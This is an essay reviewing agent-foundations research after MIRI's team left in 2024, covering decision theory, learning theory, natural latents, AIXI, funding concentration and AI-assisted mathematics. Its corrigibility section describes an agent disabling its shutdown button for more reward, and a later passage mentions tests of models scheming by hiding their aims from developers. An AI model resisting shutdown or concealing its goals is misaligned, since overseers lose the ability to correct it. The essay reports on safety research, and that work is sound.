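Before the draw, a plan to bet on black pays off for every black or yellow ball, which is 60 of the 90, so it is worth $6 whatever the mix. A plan to bet on red could be worth as little as $3, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it now ignores what yellow would have paid, black is worth nothing in the worst case, because there may be no black balls, while red is still worth at least $3. The agent then switches to red, even though its plan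 had already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping a record of what the other branches were worth. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores an extra number, the offset, with each distribution in its set. When an observation rules out some branches, the agent adds their expected value to the offset. In the urn example, the offset for each possible mix includes the value of its yellow balls, so black is still worth $6 and red $3, and the agent bets on black as planned.

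This is close to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. But the update rule covers what the agent observes and not what it works out by thinking, so it doesn't solve the separate problem of how to commit to a policy before doing the relevant mathematics.

### What CORAL has proved

Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), whose researchers have included Appel and Vinayak Pathak. In May 2024, a month before MIRI's team left, Kosoy published *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which studies repeated choices with infra-Bayesian hypotheses. She showed that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its total regret over T rounds to roughly √T, ignoring constants, so its average regret per round falls as T grows.

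Appel and Kosoy then asked which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn. On each round, a good learner should either earn close to the best guaranteed reward or learn something that helps it tell its remaining hypotheses apart. They defined a quantity that measures how much reward a learner may have to give up on a round that teaches it little. This quantity determines whether regret over T rounds can be bounded by T raised to some power below 1. Their learner predicts outcomes by imitating a prediction market, similar to the one Garrabrant and colleagues used for mathematical sentences in logical induction.

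They also improved a regret bound for agents that act over many episodes in a world with a limited number of states. With H steps in an episode, S states and A actions, the previous bound on regret over T episodes grew like H²∛(SAT²), and theirs grows like H√(S³AT). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 instead of 10,000. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only after enough episodes. The algorithm is too slow to be practical.

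In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle in a reasonable time. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen action to the average outcome. In the simplest version of their method, the learner keeps track of the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible, which form an ellipsoid.

1. If the region contains no possible outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it picks the action whose worst outcome within the region is best.
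2. It repeats the action for a block of rounds and averages the results, which removes most of the noise.
3. If the average lies outside the region, it stretches the region to include it.

Each stretch increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few of them. The learner doesn't need to determine what the equations allow in directions that its opponent never uses, and it may never do so. This version has a regret of about T^(2/3), and a more refined one reaches √T. Kosoy and Pathak also showed that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also provide efficient methods for many problems that computer scientists believe have none.

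These results are solid, but the learner they describe is far from an agent in the real world, because it can make the same kind of choice thousands of times and recover from every mistake. A real AI system might do something irreversible. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy includes irreversible mistakes, or traps, in one of CORAL's main research areas, along with logical uncertainty. Another area is well-founded counterfactuals when several agents interact. CORAL also has a candidate alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI system would infer its user's goals and pursue them.

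Aryal and colleagues, who worked through a research training programme rather than at CORAL, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner. It handles only simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard reinforcement learning agents in an environment with the kind of uncertainty the theory is meant for. It also took one box in Newcomb's problem, but this is a weak test because an agent following evidential decision theory does the same.

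MIRI had supported CORAL's agenda for years, but CORAL did not inherit it from MIRI's team. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate, which she said meant that she received funding but was not an employee and didn't know the institute's secrets. In CORAL's funding proposal, she listed MIRI among five sources that had covered about $400,000 of spending in the past year. CORAL then consisted of Kosoy and Appel. She asked for money to hire a third researcher, but the proposal raised nothing.

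### Concepts that carry over to another mind

Wentworth, who was never on MIRI's team, wants to know when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to have counterparts in another's. This matters for alignment because people can't give an AI system a goal in terms that have no equivalent in its picture of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when such counterparts must exist.

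A latent is something a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature is a latent with two useful properties:

- Mediation: once one knows the temperature, the details of one region provide no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: one can work out the temperature from either region alone.

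A latent with both properties is a natural latent, but many latents have only one. The position and speed of every particle in the first region satisfy mediation, because someone who knows them has nothing more to learn about the second region from the first. But nobody could recover them from the second region, so they fail redundancy. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph satisfies redundancy if any small patch of the bicycle reveals it, but it needn't explain everything else the patches have in common.

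Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

One half of the proof starts by assuming that Alice's latent is natural. Her latent can then be read off either part of the world, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it contains everything they share and therefore determines hers. The other half starts by assuming that Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might pick. Bob could pick the complete details of either part, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

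Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem still works when they hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. It leaves real doubt about the first majority only if the coin is within about 3 percentage points of fair, which has a probability of about 6%. On average, someone who sees only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for someone guessing between two equally likely answers. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits.

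How useful these bounds are depends on how the observations are divided. A single roll of a die gives almost no information about its bias, so the bias is a poor natural latent for 1,000 separate rolls but a much better one for the same rolls grouped into two batches of 500.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory fully explains how those parts are related, then a natural latent of the old theory has an equivalent in the new one. This addresses part of the 2021 question about ontological crises, in which an agent's goal refers to something that its better model leaves out. The theorem doesn't apply to goals whose concepts were never natural, and human values may well include many such concepts.

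The largest weakness is probably the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. A human and a far more capable AI system would disagree about many things. They need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question, but they also have to divide the world into those parts in the same way. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists without providing a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. In a neural network, somebody would have to find the latent among billions of numbers.

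Proponents of natural latents cite evidence that different minds share many concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks. This is evidence that concepts often converge, but it doesn't show that natural latents are the reason.

### When an agent predicts itself

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, predicts its environment but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside it. An obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its actions too, as part of a single stream of events. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, because researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails.

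They found a failure in about the simplest world possible. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment repeats the digit back. For some sequences of actions, the agent's confidence that the next digit will be a copy never converges to certainty, though a person would see the pattern almost at once. The agent fails because it looks for a program that generates the whole stream, including its own actions, and no program generates those actions.

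Part of the problem is that the predictor inside AIXI reserves some probability for the stream ending. Rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1 lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic environment. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce a harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave badly in practice.

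AIXI has a deeper difficulty with other agents, because its hypotheses can't include an agent like itself. Two AIXI agents that meet therefore can't model each other exactly. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described the general form of this difficulty in 1993, and it became known as the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice has a list of strategies that Bob might use, and works out her best response. Bob can learn what she does only if that response is on his own list. But if he adds it, his beliefs change, and his best response may change too, so Alice then has to add his new response to her list. A solution needs a list that already contains the best responses to itself.

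### How reflective oracles break the loop

The key idea was the reflective oracle, the imaginary device that MIRI's researchers had used to let agents reason about each other. It answers questions such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above 50%. For that question, it may answer at random only if the probability is exactly 50%.

A program can ask the oracle this question about itself and do the opposite of what the oracle answers. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%. Random answers are allowed at that probability, so there is no contradiction.

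Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Kalai and Lehrer's players instead always choose the best response to everything they believe, so the paper did not completely state or prove a solution to the original problem.

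Leike and Taylor later returned to the grain of truth problem with Wyeth and Hutter. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter et al., 2025) constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. If players with such beliefs repeatedly play a known game, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players end up choosing heads or tails at random without being told to. With Thompson sampling, the agents approach an equilibrium even if they don't know the rules of the game.

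The solution is also more realistic than the word "oracle" suggests. A program can approximate a suitable oracle better and better, although it can never compute how close the approximation is.

Kosoy and Pathak still describe the grain of truth problem as open "despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They want a general and natural class of strategies that includes a learner for that same class, and they presumably don't think that a class defined by an oracle qualifies. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a solution rather than about the proofs. Infra-Bayesianism offers a way around the problem, because a player doesn't need its opponent's exact strategy among its hypotheses if it has a true hypothesis about part of what the opponent does.

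### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. Most of the team works at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. They took the term "embedded agency" from Demski and Garrabrant and built partly on MIRI's reflective oracles, but also constructed an alternative.

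Each of their agents considers whole universes that include itself, so it can learn that its own choices are evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000, a lone cooperator gets nothing, and defecting always pays $1,000 more than cooperating. If q is the chance that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. Cooperation is better whenever q is above 50.05%, so with these payoffs the players need to be only slightly alike.

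Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity of two agents by how much shorter a joint description of them is than two separate ones. Two copies of a program take hardly more space to describe than one. Their agents start out believing that simpler universes are more likely. Universes full of similar agents are simpler to describe, so the agents expect some similarity before they see any evidence of it. This work contributes to the 2021 question of how much an agent's choice determines about something that only roughly resembles it. Earlier work often assumed that agents could read each other's code.

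But the approach avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals, which is to say what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably doesn't give. The agents use a form of evidential decision theory, so they treat their actions as news about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the weakness of that theory with the termite letter, in which an agent pays a blackmailer because paying would be good news. Meulemans and colleagues also guarantee only that each agent ends up acting well according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but they may stay wrong forever about an action the agent never takes.

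### A partial rule is enough

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proved that a predictor based on a reflective oracle learns the kind of pattern that joint AIXI failed on. In these patterns, every second digit copies the one before it, and the remaining digits can be anything. Her proof compares the predictor with another that uses the copying rule for the second digit of each pair and the original predictor's forecasts for the first.

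The oracle lets the predictor include this rival among its hypotheses. The predictor can't do much worse than any of its hypotheses, and the limit depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor can lose to the rival by at most 100 bits in total, plus a constant. The two never differ on the first digit of a pair, and the predictor loses at least one bit to the rival every time it gives the correct copy a probability of 50% or less. So that can happen only about 100 times, plus the constant, however long the stream continues.

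Kusum's result also covers rules that only give a range, such as "the next digit is a 1 with a probability between 40% and 90%". The predictions eventually move into the permitted range. Such a rule is very close to an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so Kosoy's and Wyeth's approaches are now more similar than their starting points would suggest. However, Kusum's result only covers prediction, not choosing actions.

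### AIXI Labs

Kusum did this work as a PIBBSS fellow, mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs. Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a London nonprofit that describes a core team of three, with Hutter as research director. Its funders include UK AISI's Alignment Project. AIXI Labs is the clearest case of a new organization with an agenda like MIRI's old one. In its announcement, it calls its long-term aim of reducing confusion about intelligence, corrigibility and alignment "not so different from MIRI's (historical) research mission". Unlike MIRI after 2018, it intends to publish openly, mainly because it doubts there is enough time left for its theory to speed up AI development.

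Wyeth's plans have moved in the same direction as MIRI's. His series *AIXI Agent foundations* had proposed the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for the field. By the time he announced AIXI Labs, he was increasingly convinced that superintelligence might be quite near, and was turning from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct work on safety. So AIXI Labs may not support the older questions for long. It plans to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous, and to test safety measures on agents built from language models.

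One reader of the announcement doubted that AIXI is a good model of the systems companies are building. In AIXI, the reward is just what the agent maximizes, whereas developers use reward to convey what they want and keep changing their training methods to convey it better. The reader expected these efforts to keep shaping AI systems as they become more capable, and suggested studying agents that try to work out what a person wants. Wyeth's group might answer that such an agent could still learn to influence the person. AIXI Labs considers the central question to be how to teach an agent to act for people without corrupting the teaching.

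The theory also leaves trust in a successor largely unexplained. In their paper on joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. But they consider its attitude to self-improvement an open question, because an agent with unlimited computing power has no obvious need for a smarter successor.

### Corrigibility

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had published a proposal for the shutdown problem before MIRI's team left. His idea was to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. They would then have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late.

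This changes the earlier shutdown calculation, in which an agent disabled its button because doing so earned 9 points, compared with an average of 6 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent never compares running to the end with stopping early. If it runs to the end, it gets 10 points without tampering and 9 with it, so it has no reason to tamper. In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose between longer and shorter runs at random, as a first test of whether training can produce this pattern. These agents are still far simpler than a large model that has learned its preferences from human text.

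Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, published *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (CAST) in June 2024, the month MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave. It argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI system's only goal instead of adding it to others that might conflict with it. Harms has since published serious flaws he found in the proposal. His work shows that research on corrigibility did not depend on the Agent Foundations team, even within MIRI.

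AIXI Labs is taking a third approach, based on Michael Cohen's research on cautious versions of AIXI. It hopes to bring these agents closer to ideal corrigibility while building practical versions of them. No group has yet answered the 2021 question of how an agent can get a more capable successor to accept correction when the successor's goal gives it a reason to resist.

### Decision theory and training elsewhere

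Other groups were already studying decisions that involve copies and predictors. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London were working on cooperation between similar decision-makers in the 2010s. Caspar Oesterheld, who had worked there, continued this research at Carnegie Mellon University with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, whose group also predates 2024. In one of their models, each player learns a number that describes how similar the other player is, and Meulemans and colleagues present their own theory as a generalization of that approach. This research mostly concerns what agents achieve when they interact, rather than a general account of logical counterfactuals.

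Some philosophers have moved towards more practical questions. Ben Levinstein, who had defended functional decision theory with Soares, co-wrote *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). The paper draws on economists' work about when to hand a decision to somebody who knows more but wants something slightly different. This is a version of robust delegation in which the AI system doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed Levinstein among the people working on safety at Anthropic.

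Dovetail, Alex Altair's small group, runs a fellowship for people who want to do mathematical research on agency. It too began before the closure. It probably contributes to the old agenda mainly by bringing in new researchers, since Altair's own questions, such as how to tell whether a trained system contains an agent, are not among the ten from 2021.

Work on subsystem alignment had moved furthest from MIRI. After the 2019 paper on learned optimization, researchers routinely ran experiments on whether training might produce a system with its own goals. Arb Research's list of OpenAI's work from 2025, for example, includes a test of training models against scheming, which means hiding their aims from their developers. These researchers study existing models, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had asked how any search for solutions could avoid producing a system with its own goals.

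### The ten questions

In the table, "changed" means that outside groups study a related question instead, and "dropped" means that none of the groups described here studies the question directly. Former members of MIRI's team still work on several of the questions, including the two that outside groups have dropped.

| Question open in 2021 | Outside the former team | Main work, and when it began |
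|---|---|---|
| Logical counterfactuals | Changed | Meulemans and colleagues (2025) use evidential reasoning instead; CORAL (2018) seeks counterfactuals for several agents |
| Copies and predictors | Continued | Center on Long-Term Risk (2010s), Conitzer's group (before 2024), Meulemans and colleagues (2025) |
| Logical updatelessness | Dropped | None; infra-Bayesian updating covers observations only |
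| Logical uncertainty | Continued | CORAL, as part of an agenda from 2018 |
| Multi-level models | Changed | Wentworth and Lorell ask when concepts translate, in work that goes back to 2021 |
| Ontological crises | Continued | Wentworth and Lorell, for goals that refer to natural latents |
| Vingean reflection | Dropped | None; CORAL and AIXI Labs mention self-improvement as a topic for later |
| Value learning | Continued | CORAL (2018) and AIXI Labs (2026) |
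| Corrigibility | Continued | Thornley (before the closure), Harms at MIRI (June 2024), AIXI Labs (2026) |
| Subsystem alignment | Changed | AI companies and others test trained models, following the 2019 paper |

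## What the episode shows about depending on one organization

In mid-2024 agent foundations probably lost a third or more of its full-time researchers because two people at MIRI had changed their minds about how much time was left. In most fields no two people could have that effect. Suppose ten researchers each have a 10% chance of losing their funding in a given year. On average one loses it, whether they share a sponsor or each have their own. But if they share a sponsor, there is a 10% chance that all ten lose it together, compared with one in ten billion if ten sponsors decide independently. If one researcher leaves, the other nine can teach a replacement the unpublished ideas, which possibly nobody could do if all ten left.

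Real sponsors are less independent than the arithmetic assumes. People who pay for AI safety research mostly follow the same news about AI, so if one decides that theory is too slow, others may well do the same. More sponsors would have protected the field, but by less than if they made their decisions independently.

### Salaries and a few people's beliefs

Depending on one organization did the clearest harm to salaries. MIRI had the money to keep the team and did not identify any of the team's results as wrong, but the jobs still ended when Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope. The field now depends less on MIRI, but not much less on individuals. One private donor paid for most of Demski's first year, and all the money in SFF's 2025 round came from Jaan Tallinn. If Tallinn stopped believing in this work, several of the field's best-known theorists would have to start fundraising again.

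On the other hand, the field might never have grown without a stubborn sponsor. A committee of funders would have been less likely to end the work suddenly, but also less likely to start it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers and advisers were mostly unimpressed in 2016, and a theorist who had to persuade such a panel every two years would probably have moved to another subject. MIRI kept funding the work for eight more years, the last few without much hope.

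### Unpublished results

When Demski asked for funding for 2025, he wrote that many results and ideas about tiling were unpublished, and that his main aim for the year was to make some of them publishable. He knew of nobody else still working on the subject. If he had taken an ordinary job, much of this material might have been lost.

Because MIRI employed so many of the field's researchers, its policy of keeping most results private affected a large part of the field at once. If MIRI had been one of ten groups of equal size, the same policy would have affected a tenth of the research. MIRI chose this policy, and an organization that dominates a field can just as easily publish everything.

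The closure seems to have made more of the work public, since Demski wanted to publish more openly once he left. Researchers outside the old team could also build on the papers MIRI had already published, as the Google team and Wyeth's group both did with reflective oracles. Outsiders cannot resume the engineering-heavy programme of 2017, because they have never seen its details. The closure didn't cause that problem, since MIRI had scaled the programme back more than three years before it closed the Agent Foundations team.

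### The exit as a verdict

In one online discussion, a commenter argued that MIRI's exit should count against less popular approaches to AI safety in general. The commenter reasoned that the decision was an informed judgement, because MIRI had been the first to fund such research and still had plenty of money when it stopped. The commenter also wrote that MIRI had stopped all funding of safety research, but it kept a small amount in-house.

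The person they were arguing with agreed that the work MIRI used to fund was unlikely to yield many useful results, but objected to extending that judgment to all theory. This person was optimistic about natural abstractions, agents with incomplete preferences (the idea behind Thornley's shutdown proposal) and two mathematical approaches to understanding what neural networks learn. As far as this person knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had not been considering most of these.

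This is a good reply if MIRI concluded that its approach was wrong. But MIRI said it stopped for lack of time, and that reason applies to any theory that would take as long, whoever works on it. A funder who expects superhuman AI within three years therefore has reason to doubt all of these approaches, while one who expects it in twenty has little reason to follow MIRI in dropping any of them.

How much a funder can infer about the quality of the research from MIRI's exit depends on how selective MIRI's leaders were, and they were pessimistic about most alignment proposals. Suppose they would give up on 95% of the research programmes that are going to fail and 90% of those that could succeed. A funder who gave a programme a 50% chance of being able to succeed should then lower that only to about 49% when they abandon it. But people usually overrate their own projects, so abandoning one is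 probably stronger evidence than dismissing somebody else's. That makes the exit more informative than this calculation implies, though still not decisive.

Little evidence suggests that funders treated MIRI's exit as decisive. SFF turned Demski down in 2024 but was generous to the field a year later. Open Philanthropy had formed its low opinion of the research eight years before MIRI left. No funder seems to have publicly given the exit as a reason for refusing a grant, although funders rarely explain refusals.

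### Newcomers

MIRI used to offer both training and a job afterwards. Demski, for example, attended his first MIRI workshop in 2012 and joined the team in 2017. Since the closure, newcomers have had several programmes to choose from, including AFFINE's seminar, Dovetail's fellowship, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp, but no obvious employer. After finishing a programme, they usually have to persuade a grant-maker to support an unknown theorist, and even Demski needed months to find a donor.

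The programmes also compete for the same few experienced mentors, and AFFINE found them scarce. It is too early to measure the effect on the field. If getting from a first workshop to a research post typically takes five years, as it did for Demski, a shortage that began in 2024 would not be obvious until about 2029.

### Scientific fields that lost a leader

In *Superstar Extinction*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active affected their co-authors' research. They used data on 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, and compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators had not died. The co-authors' output, counting papers in widely cited journals more heavily, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

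Azoulay and colleagues then tested several explanations. If the stars had mattered because they helped colleagues get grants, co-authors whose star had ties to government grant panels should have suffered most, but they did not. Co-authors who worked at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere. The loss was larger when the star was heavily cited, and it reached 12.2% for co-authors who worked on the most similar topics. This suggests the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though the evidence is circumstantial.

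People who had never worked with the star published more in the star's subfield after the death. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working when they died with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. Each subfield consisted of the papers that a search algorithm rated closest in topic to one of the star's recent papers. After a death, the star's past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everybody else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

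Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The stars had probably not kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They were also slower to enter when the star's collaborators still controlled much of the funding. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so other subfields lost the papers that this one gained.

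If the percentages from the life sciences applied to agent foundations, MIRI's departure would have shrunk the field, because MIRI was such a large part of it. In the life sciences, a star's collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers in an average subfield. A 20.7% decline in their output removes 2.3% of the subfield's papers, and an 8.6% increase in everybody else's adds 7.7%, so the subfield grows by about 5%. By a rough headcount, MIRI had ten of the 18 full-time researchers in agent foundations. The same two changes would remove 11.5% of the field's work and add 3.8%, so the field would shrink by about 8%. At these rates, a field grows only if the leader's circle does less than about 29% of the work.

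Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. They suggest that newcomers may take over more easily in fields where researchers work alone or in very small groups, as they do in agent foundations. But the life sciences had a huge supply of potential newcomers, most of whom already had jobs. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members. Agent foundations has far fewer potential newcomers. Some outsiders arrived after 2024, such as the Google team, but most of the outside groups now working on MIRI's old questions had started before MIRI left.

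### Why a closure is different from a death

When MIRI closed its team, the researchers lost their salaries, but everyone with the ideas was still alive. In principle, this is easier to repair than the loss of a scientist's ideas when the scientist dies, because money can bring people back to a subject. Repair becomes harder as they settle into other jobs and forget the details.

Outsiders may also interpret a closure differently from a researcher's sudden death. A death isn't evidence about whether a line of research is promising, and it removes a rival whom newcomers might have been afraid to challenge. MIRI's leaders left agent foundations while telling everybody that it was unlikely to produce results in time, so an ambitious young mathematician might see their departure as a warning rather than an opening.

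The most important difference is that the outcome is harder to interpret in MIRI's case. Azoulay and his co-authors chose sudden deaths for their first study because the timing has nothing to do with how the research is going. MIRI closed its team because of how its leaders thought the research was going. If the field then declines, the cause may be the closure or the weaknesses that MIRI's leaders saw in the field.

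### Whether the work deserved to shrink

A rival explanation is that agent foundations shrank because it was not producing enough. This could mean that the research would never have helped, or that it would have helped too late. Alex Altair's 2025 essay, *Agent foundations*, defended working without experiments, and the comments below it include a long argument about the first claim.

His main critic argued that a theorist who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot find out that a theory is the wrong one for the problem, and can go on proving correct theorems forever. The critic's example was John Wentworth, who had once warned that it is a bad sign when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly. According to the critic, Wentworth later tried to turn his theory quickly into something practical, failed, and did not seem worried.

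Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He constantly asks himself whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. But after more than three years he did not yet have a testable theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. His reply answers the charge that he doesn't care whether the theory is true, but it also confirms that a funder has little evidence for judging the work in the meantime.

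When another sceptic asked for testable predictions, Cole Wyeth, who later founded AIXI Labs, gave a more concrete answer. The theory behind AIXI describes an ideal way to predict the output of an unknown program. Wyeth had predicted that large language models would do this fairly well without special training, and they apparently did. He admitted that the connection was loose. Still, this modest success shows that researchers can use this kind of theory to make predictions about existing systems.

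The participants also disagreed about which science to compare the field with. Altair's favourite precedent is Alan Turing, who he thought had worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and turned out to be useful for computers only later. This weakens Altair's case, because he needs examples of people who set out to solve a practical problem with theory alone and succeeded. Turing's paper fits the critic's view that people remember the few theories that proved useful and forget the rest.

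Mateusz Bagiński, who later created AFFINE, thought agency might resemble the behaviour of complex systems more than it resembles computation. In biology, for example, researchers first observed that an animal's energy use rises more slowly than its weight, and only later derived the pattern from how blood vessels branch. If agency is like that, theorists will need observations before they know what to explain.

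The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who once argued that intelligence is more like what sociologists study than like planetary motion, so the search for elegant equations may fail. Ngo then replied in the discussion that he had changed his mind "dramatically" and now thought even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. A sponsor should not be very confident either way when informed people reverse their views on so basic a question.

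The research since 2024 counts against the claim that the work was worthless. With little money, a few people have found conditions under which an agent can trust decisions it can't predict, and have proved when two minds' concepts must match. But none of the questions open in 2021 has been settled, which fits the second claim, made by MIRI, that the research produces results too slowly. Altair partly agrees with MIRI's priorities. He wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining his field, but he works on theory because he is better at it.

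The rival explanation is probably right about why MIRI stopped, but it doesn't explain why the effect on the field was so large. Soares and Yudkowsky made a defensible judgement about speed. In a field with many employers, others would have judged the same evidence for themselves, and some would have continued the research.

### No second field to compare

That last claim is plausible, but one case cannot prove it. Azoulay and his co-authors had 31,142 comparison subfields, while agent foundations has no counterpart with five sponsors instead of one, so we can't tell how many of the jobs would have survived with more sponsors. All five might have reached the same conclusion as MIRI after GPT-4. A field with fewer than twenty researchers may also be too small to divide among several organizations, each with its own offices, fundraising and mentors.

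The case is also a biased sample, because people pay attention to fields whose leaders leave. A sponsor who keeps a hopeless subject going for another decade also does harm, but that harm is rarely studied. Two and a half years is also a short time in which to look for effects, since the decline in co-authors' output in the 2010 study became statistically clear only three to four years after the death.

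### Restarting the agenda with AI systems

A research programme that loses its staff may now need far fewer new people to recover than it once did, because AI can do advanced mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same month, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a proof in the proof checker Lean that came via Anthropic's Claude. Demski already does much of his research with Claude.

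Some of the old agenda is in a form that AI systems could work on. For instance, someone who had never met the original team could ask an AI system to look for the missing conditions in the conjecture by Demski and his co-authors about a usable updateless decision theory.

Other parts of the agenda have not been stated exactly. For example, nobody has yet defined what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had an exact statement from the start, so mathematicians knew what a proof would have to show. An AI system could prove a thousand correct theorems about a bad definition and still not solve the problem. In the five-and-ten problem, a valid proof leads the agent to take the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill.

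Choosing definitions requires research judgement, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models exercise it. Ten AI safety researchers individually scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident in both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

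The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. But a theorist's most valuable contribution is often to notice that the question is wrong. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, also found that models were bad at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, although citations may be a poor measure of judgement.

These results don't show that AI models will remain poor judges. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think longer. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* also pointed out that the model had no web search, and estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. All the proposals were for experiments, so the study didn't directly test how well models judge mathematical definitions.

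Before the discussions, and counting judgements made with any level of confidence, human researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make mistakes independently, each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and a majority of five would be right about 72% of the time. Many of these pairs were close, so it may be easier to judge an entire field. Still, if experts are this unreliable, it is risky to let one or two of them decide whether a field keeps most of its staff.

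AI systems can also help with definitions indirectly, because researchers judge a definition partly by what follows from it, as they did with logical induction. A researcher with a capable theorem prover could work out the consequences of many candidate definitions in the time one used to take, and discard those with absurd results, so a very small group could do a lot. But somebody has to propose the candidates and recognize which results are absurd, and few people outside MIRI's old team have had practice at that.
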